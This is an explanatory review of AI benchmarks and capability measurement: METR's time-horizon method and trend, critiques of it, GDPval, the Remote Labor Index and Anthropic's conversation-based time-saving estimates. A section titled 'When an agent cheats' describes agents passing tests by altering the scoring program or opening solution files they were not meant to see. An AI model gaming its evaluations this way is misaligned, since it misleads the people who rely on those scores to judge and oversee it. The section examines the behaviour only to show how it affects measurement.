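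Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, working as an agent with tools. A program scored the results, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. On the RE-Bench tasks, an agent succeeded if it matched the average score people reached in about eight hours. METR also gave less weight to tasks that closely resembled one another, so four such tasks counted as much as two unrelated ones.

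### From success rates to a horizon

Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *h*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *h* is the task's human-alone time, and *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* measures how steeply *p* falls each time *h* doubles. METR chooses the *H* and *β* that best fit the agent's results. When *h* equals *H*, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%.

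Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For a success rate of 80%, *x* must be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 10 hours. That is 10 / 2^2.31, or about 2 hours. The same curve gives these success rates:

| Human-alone time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
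| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The agent thus fails on some half-hour tasks and completes some that take a person a full week.

In METR's paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That ratio of almost 11 implies a slope of about 0.4. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%, so whether it looks like a large advance depends on the success rate used.

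Employers who need 98% reliability would care about a much shorter horizon, which is less than 7 minutes on the example's curve. But METR does not have enough tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. Faulty tasks are also a bigger problem at high success rates. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

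Doubling the horizon may save little labour on short tasks. With the same slope, an increase from 10 to 20 hours raises the success rate on 30-minute tasks from 93% to 96%. If instructing and checking take 5 minutes per task and a person redoes the failures, human labour per task falls by 13%, from about 7.1 minutes to 6.2.

### Horizons from 2019 to early 2026

The horizon of the best models has risen from seconds to hours. The first figure in this table comes from METR's paper, and the others are the rounded values in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

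| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every six months. In its 2025 paper, METR fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It also found signs of faster growth in 2024 and early 2025. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year if it doubles every 207 days, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

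The paper also examined a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. However, o1 was failing on harder tasks, so the two sets of failures aren't directly comparable.

METR trusts the trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between an early model's horizon and a later one's may still be about right.

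### How the tasks ran out

A test needs tasks that the best models fail, and by early 2026 METR had few left. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been a statistical artefact. METR later warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

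With so few long tasks, a few successes can change the measured horizon a lot. If an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks that each take humans about 16 hours, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solved 13, a curve with a slope of 0.6 would put its horizon at about 33 hours.

The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Measuring more is expensive. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours if everyone finishes on schedule, and would cost $18,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used to value work on the speedrun. Some attempts would probably fail, and their times wouldn't count toward the average.

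### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

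The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes both figures to the news site The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year. That doubling time is longer than the 89-day estimate from January but much shorter than the 207 days in the original paper.

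A rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September would be a doubling every four months, which agrees fairly well with the reported trend. This is only weak evidence for the trend, because the two horizons come from different task suites and the February figure has a very wide margin of error.

The longer tasks let METR test models that were too capable for the old suite, but they also make it rely more on estimated human times. Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Developers in METR's randomised trial could tell long issues from short ones in advance, but they often misjudged how long a particular issue would take. The issues in that trial usually took hours rather than weeks.

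Random errors in time estimates partly cancel out across many tasks, but an error that grows with task length does not. Suppose estimators judge one-hour tasks correctly but estimate 40 hours for tasks that really take 20. A model that progresses from one-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks will seem to have gained 5.3 doublings instead of 4.3, so the doubling time will look about 19% shorter than it is.

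### Tasks that need judgement

The update also includes work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether the tests would be worth using. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful.

Models have made some progress on this task. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A model can clear the bar without producing a useful test, because METR may have no reason to run a competently designed one.

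Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar task in September 2026, as one of five in its evaluation of Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). That task used a collection of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Ratings let researchers score judgement, but they also limit what the test can detect. If people supplied the ratings, a model that judged the arguments better than they did would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

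These tasks have not yet produced a trend comparable to the one for software. There are only a few of them, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

One possible reason for the gap is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as with code and mathematics. It may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, so a model gets far less practice at choosing one. If that is the reason, the time horizon could keep doubling while AI improves much more slowly at deciding what work is worth doing.

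### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Even ordinary software jobs are often messier than METR's tasks. Lee points out that workplace jobs depend on other jobs and other people, that goals can change midway, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a result is good. A self-contained, automatically scored task leaves out most of this.

METR's 2025 paper tested how much the difference matters. METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at similar rates on both, and progress on the messier tasks showed no plateau.

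This suggests that the chart overstates the length of the real jobs an AI can complete, but not necessarily how fast that length is growing. The evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks in the suite had results clear enough for a program to score.

Knowledge of the code also makes a large difference. METR gave some of its own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An AI with a 10-hour horizon may therefore manage only jobs that would take someone who maintains the code between 33 minutes and 2 hours. This is consistent with METR's randomised trial, in which AI slowed down developers who had worked on their projects for years.

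Records from AI companies also show shorter horizons on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee notes that agents can also exceed their measured horizons on very well-specified projects. The rewrite of Bun in Rust, which had exhaustive tests, is a likely example, but its creator supervised the agents throughout, so it doesn't count as an autonomous success. The employee also explains that forecasts made in January 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later.

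### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each human-alone time as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable.

Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Assuming that all the times were wrong in the same direction had a much larger effect. If that shared error is as large as the typical difference between two people, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the noise in the model's own results.

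An error of this kind doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. If one model has a horizon of 2 hours and a later one has a horizon of 8 hours, the horizon has doubled twice. If every task takes 1.5 times as long as METR thought, the horizons become 3 and 12 hours, which is still two doublings.

METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task, which probably makes its horizons too short. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in 3 hours, and the other three give up after 6. METR would record 3 hours, although most of these people would have needed more than 6. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

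ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. For example, the time for a one-hour task might be accurate, while an "eight-hour" task would take a typical professional 16 hours. A model that progressed from the first task to the second would have gained four doublings instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter.

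METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, shows that errors that vary with difficulty can matter. For models from 2024, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's own suite but about 70 on SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests one possible reason is that the benchmark's time estimates are for a programmer who already knows the code, which may make the easier tasks look shorter than they would be for a contractor. That would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. The reanalysis is therefore evidence that the doubling time is robust to many kinds of error in the human times, but not to errors that vary with difficulty.

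### Tasks that are hard for people but not for AI

Even accurate human times would be an imperfect measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. A person may need an hour to read 300 pages of documentation that an AI can process in seconds. Another one-hour task may depend on noticing that a button is in the wrong place on the screen, which could be harder for an AI.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to measure how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian replaced that assumption with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. He combined it with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from who gets it right.

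The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means 30-minute tasks were about as hard for AI as 2-minute tasks, even though they take a person 15 times as long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 40, or 3.3 doublings. Nearly three of those doublings fall in the flat region, so they may represent less progress than the same number before or after. A trend that starts in 2024 probably includes part of the flat region, which would make it look too steep. The flat region can't account for the rise from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which lies entirely above it.

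Fithian's version also predicts results better on data held back from the fitting. He suggests keeping time horizons but publishing them with diagnostic plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. These plots matter more as suites add longer tasks, because a flat or steep region among the new tasks would distort the latest part of the trend. Kinniment and colleagues' update includes an appendix of diagnostics.

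### Is the exponential trend built into the method?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that steady doubling follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. Its author also tried to calculate the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks the model had solved.

A hypothetical suite with tasks spread evenly across the 16 doublings from 1 second to 18 hours shows why that might work. Each doubling of the horizon raises the average success rate by about 6 percentage points, one-sixteenth of the full range, so a model that solves 56% of the tasks has about twice the horizon of one that solves 50%. The same progress could appear as a steadily rising score on one chart and as exponential growth in the horizon on another.

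But the logistic curve doesn't determine when models improve. If scores rose by 6 points in the first four months of a year and by 1 point in the next four, the line on METR's chart would bend. A steady doubling time is therefore a real finding about the pace of progress on these tasks. Still, calling that progress exponential depends on using human time as the scale. If human time is a poor guide to difficulty, a forecaster can learn little from the exponential shape.

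The same post raises two possible selection effects. METR mainly adds models that it thinks will advance the frontier, so disappointing ones are less likely to appear, though this should have little effect on a trend in the best available models. AI companies also work hard to improve on the kinds of task METR uses, which could make the horizon grow faster than the ability to do software work in general.

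### When an agent cheats

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. It might alter the program that scores it, or find the solution in a file it was not supposed to open. The horizon then depends on how METR counts such attempts.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. With a slope of 0.6, the three ways of counting give these results:

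| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 62.5% | 14 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 21 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done. But the resulting figure, the lowest, may understate what the agent can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the agent would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the others, which could be too generous if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck. The highest figure, which counts cheating as success, measures how well the agent can get past the scoring program. That may interest someone studying the risks of AI, but it has little to do with software work. A trend that mixes these rules could rise or fall because agents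 cheat more often, even if they get no better at programming.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks may not hold in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to several other benchmarks. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. On tasks where an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

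If horizons in both groups double every four months, a factor of 40 to 100 means that visual computer use is about 21 to 27 months behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year). METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the doubling times differed greatly between domains.

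A time horizon could be correct for one domain, such as chess, but useless as a guide to what computers can do in general. Suppose a researcher in the late 1990s had ranked chess positions by how long a grandmaster needed to find the best move. The best chess programs might have had horizons of hours, even though computers still couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs, which takes a person less than a second.

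For some activities, it isn't clear what human time to assign. METR found that models could correctly answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but doubted that a time horizon was the right measure. A question may concern a single scene, and a person who knew where to look could answer it in under a minute.

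## Tests built from professional work outside programming

METR's time horizon relies mainly on software tasks, as do most tests of AI agents, but few people write software for a living. To measure the mismatch, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They had an AI model match a sample of these tasks to the fields of work and activities in O*NET. In a check of 90 examples, human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention even though most of their work happens on computers:

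| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think that benchmark designers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to check. This can distort a benchmark's overall score. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's tasks are in computing, and an AI completes 80% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its overall score is 60%. If computing made up 7.6% of the tasks, which is its share of jobs, the same AI would score 34%.

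Three projects have sampled work more widely. OpenAI started from the largest sectors of the US economy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI started from jobs that freelancers had already done, and a group at MIT started from O*NET's list of tasks.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers well-paid office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if an AI model classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

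People from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks and based each one on something they had produced at work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the expert made in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores use 220 of them, five for each occupation.

The experts reported how long each task takes, and other people in the occupation checked their figures. The median task in the subset takes 5 hours and the longest takes 100. The paper gives two different averages, 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in its cost analysis and 9.5 hours in a table of task characteristics.

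To score an AI model, graders from the same occupation compare the AI's product with the expert's, both unlabelled, and pick the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the scores partly reflect personal taste.

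When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

### How review time reduces the saving

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the experts. But an employer can't save that much time, because somebody has to check the AI's products. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total with a version of the earlier formula for the labour requirement that adds the AI's own time and leaves out the time someone spends writing instructions:

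*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the AI takes, *R* is the time an expert needs to review its product, *w* is the share of products that are good enough, and *H* is the human-alone time.

The average task took 404 minutes without AI. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which implies that it took about 4.5 minutes, and graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a product the first time they saw a task. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, so a person would still have to do the other 61% of tasks. The average total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.12, or 1.14 if only human time counts.

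The first two rows of the table below use the paper's results for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The other rows assume higher success rates but keep the time GPT-5 took to do the work and the time the reviewer took to check it.

| Success rate | Minutes per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 | 0.87 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 316 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 215 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 |

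People would have lost time using GPT-4o. A model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks to break even, because reviewing its output takes about 28% as long as doing the task without it. Even a model that never failed would make experts only 3.6 times faster if they kept spending 109 minutes checking its work.

The expert could ask the AI to try again until it succeeds, instead of redoing a failed task. The average time is then (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.39. For GPT-4o, this would more than double the time, because the expert would review eight products on average to find a good one.

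The calculation is probably too harsh in assuming that someone redoes the whole task whenever the AI's product loses to the expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and the most common verdict was that its product was acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people had to redo only the tasks with those verdicts, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%, and the speed-up would be 2.2.

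Other omissions make AI look better than it is. GDPval's requests explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. Writing a complete request is therefore part of the work, but the formula leaves out the time it takes. The formula also assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the time needed to redo the task. About 3% of GPT-5's failures, or roughly 2% of everything it produced, were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. The harm from one such mistake could outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

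### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects. The researchers hired freelancers on Upwork to supply work they had already done, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs, video games and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product. The freelancers also reported their hours and the price. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

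The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to finish the project alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a majority think its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work fails.

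When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were obvious. Common examples were a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of the requested 8 minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one picture to the next. About 18% of the AI submissions had corrupted, empty or unusable files, 36% were incomplete, and 46% were of poor quality, with some having several of these problems. The successes included separating vocals from music, designing logos, and writing code for interactive charts.

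The projects Manus completed had cost $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for all the projects. That share is about half of Manus's success rate by number of projects, so it had mostly completed cheap ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of buying the whole set of projects. For each project, they use the lowest price for an acceptable result, whether from a freelancer or an AI. Suppose freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI can do only the cheapest one, for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. This works like a price index with a fixed basket, but it leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work and of the failed attempts a client would pay for before finding out which projects the AI can do.

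Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects (Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 8.3% for Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.17% for the previous leader, Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the evaluators also used better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), so the models account for only part of the increase.

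### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

In 2025, GPT-5 succeeded on 39% of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. A forecaster who saw only the first score would have had a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the second.

The standard for success probably isn't the main reason. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, and GDPval may even be stricter in some cases, since a usable report fails if the grader prefers the expert's. On the Remote Labor Index, slightly less polished work can pass if it satisfies the brief equally well and a client would accept it.

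The kind of product matters more. Much of GDPval consists of the documents, spreadsheets and presentations that office workers produce, though it also includes some audio, video and design files. Many of the freelance projects end in an animation, a 3D model or a playable game. An agent has to watch, rotate or play such a product to check it, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not verify their work and fix mistakes. A model that writes well can therefore fail most of these projects without being bad at office work.

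The projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 hours in GDPval. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Longer projects have more places to fail. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Both tests supply the context a worker would normally have to gather. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, as the experiment with shorter ones showed. The freelance briefs come with all the necessary files, but they may leave more decisions about style and quality to the agent. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unknown how much of the gap each one explains.

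The two tests also sample different parts of the economy. According to Wang and colleagues, GDPval includes tasks from 48% of O*NET's broad fields of work, as many as any of the 43 benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index covers 22%, but they could examine only nine of its public projects. A field counts as covered if a test includes even one task from it, so neither percentage shows how closely a test's mix of tasks matches the hours people work in each field.

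A low success rate doesn't always mean a small saving. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes, or 0.19 hours, to check the AI's work on a freelance project. Fable 5 succeeded 16.1% of the time, so the formula used for GDPval, leaving out the AI's own time, gives 0.19 + 0.839 × 28.9, or 24.4 hours, for a project that takes a human 28.9 hours. That is a speed-up of 1.18, slightly more than GPT-5's on GDPval, because checking takes up so little of a long project. The estimate is generous because the evaluators could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's finished product, which a real client would not have, and because the calculation assumes that the AI succeeds as often on long projects as on short ones.

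### Rising tides and crashing waves

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use a few hundred examples of real work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks but used invented examples. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the O*NET tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. They then had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of these tasks that included all the necessary information. They tested 41 AI models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on these examples and limited answers to 700 words.

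The raters were Americans on the survey platform Prolific with at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each first confirmed that an example was realistic, then rated answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The revised version of the study has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks, and 60% of the answers scored at least 7.

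Success hardly depended on how long a task takes. Mertens and colleagues estimated

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × log₁₀(*h*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *h* is the human-alone time, and *α* sets the overall level. The slope *β* was −0.27. If models succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks, this slope implies that they succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks. The same regression on METR's original data gave a slope of −1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. (METR's curves for single models are steeper still.) In 11 of the 22 job families, the researchers could not detect any decline with length at all.

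How steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer affects how much warning workers get. With a steep curve, a modest improvement can take AI from failing at most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. With a flat curve, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide, so workers can see the change coming. Success rates can still rise quickly in that case, and workers have fewer kinds of text-based work to move into.

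The first version of the study, from March 2026, found that the length of task AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. With more data, the revised version puts it at 2.7 months. Either figure looks similar to METR's recent doubling times, but the comparison is misleading. If *δ* is the monthly increase in the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), then

doubling time = |*β*| × log₁₀(2) / *δ*

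so a flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time even if success rates rise no faster. With the same *δ* and the slope from METR's data, the 2.7 months would become about 11. On a completely flat curve, the tiniest improvement would extend the feasible length without limit.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how success rates change. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which sounds much slower than task length doubling every 2.7 months, although both figures come from the same data. By mid-2024, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 60% success, but the length they could manage with 80% success never exceeded about five minutes. If the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, judged by the minimally sufficient standard. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because growth in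 computing power may slow.

It isn't clear why the curve is so flat. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten it, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference from METR. They suggest that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with a bug to find or a known algorithm to implement, whereas many workplace tasks have several acceptable answers. The field of work alone doesn't seem to explain the flat curve, since their computing and mathematical tasks had a slope of only −0.29.

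The short text format of the answers may also contribute. The computing tasks would take a person 20 hours on average, and few 20-hour jobs end in a text of under 700 words. Raters may have judged something closer to a plan or a summary than the full result, and a good plan for a long job isn't much harder to write than one for a short job. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the length limit rarely cut them off. But models might have attempted more if they had been told to produce complete files. In GDPval they were, and their success fell steadily as tasks got longer.

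### Parity on GDPval and the wider economy

GPT-5.2's parity with experts had little visible effect on the economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in February 2026 that benchmarks like GDPval fail as early indicators because their tasks are "clean" and close-ended, while real work is messy. Benchmark designers need tests they can run quickly and repeatedly, which limits their choice of tasks. GDPval fits this explanation imperfectly, since its main scores depend on human graders who spend over an hour on each comparison. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

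The author of Epoch AI's article tried to get AI to do three pieces of his own work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

| Task | Result in early 2026 | When he gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page that runs an economic model | The page worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | After about forty comments from him, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
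| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

He thought the web page would take a person several days, while copying an article takes him about two hours. AI struggled badly with the shorter task, which required operating ordinary websites. His forecasts are one person's guesses, but the experiment shows how much a test can miss when the AI is given all the files and has to produce only one thing.

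The weak economic effects don't prove that GDPval's tasks are unrepresentative. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and only a few months had passed since GDPval's release. Their cost formula also predicts a modest saving at parity. If half of the AI's products are good enough and experts spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, the work goes only 1.28 times as fast. That speed-up applies only to tasks that already have a complete written request.

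Epoch AI proposes having people in many occupations regularly try AI on tasks from their own work, which would be less rigorous but more realistic. The tasks would have to change over time. For example, Epoch AI's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI learned to write better ones, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which the original list of tasks might not include.

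## Time savings estimated from conversations with Claude

Epoch AI wants people to try AI regularly on tasks from their own work. Many already do, and AI companies have records of it. Anthropic uses its records for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. These records cover tasks that nobody designed as a test, but they don't show how long each task would have taken without AI, so Anthropic has Claude estimate it.

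To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers work with totals rather than individual conversations. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, including which O*NET task it most resembles. The system then discards any group with too few conversations or users. In the January edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 O*NET tasks in a million conversations from one week of November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations, and the most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6%.

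Matching a conversation to an O*NET task doesn't show how much work the conversation involved. Correcting an error in software can mean changing one line or rewriting half the program.

### From a conversation to hours saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tries to fill this gap using 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimates the human-alone time, meaning the hours a competent professional would need to do what the AI did. The prompt includes an instruction to assume that this professional has the necessary skills, background information and tools.

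A separate prompt asks how many minutes the user spent on the task with Claude, including typing, reading, thinking and reviewing. Claude writes a few sentences of reasoning before giving each number. The researchers take the median estimates for each O*NET task and calculate

saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ human-alone time)

Claude estimated that curriculum development would take 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it. That is a time saving of 96%, or a speed-up of about 25 times. At a teacher's average wage, the 4.5 hours would cost $115.

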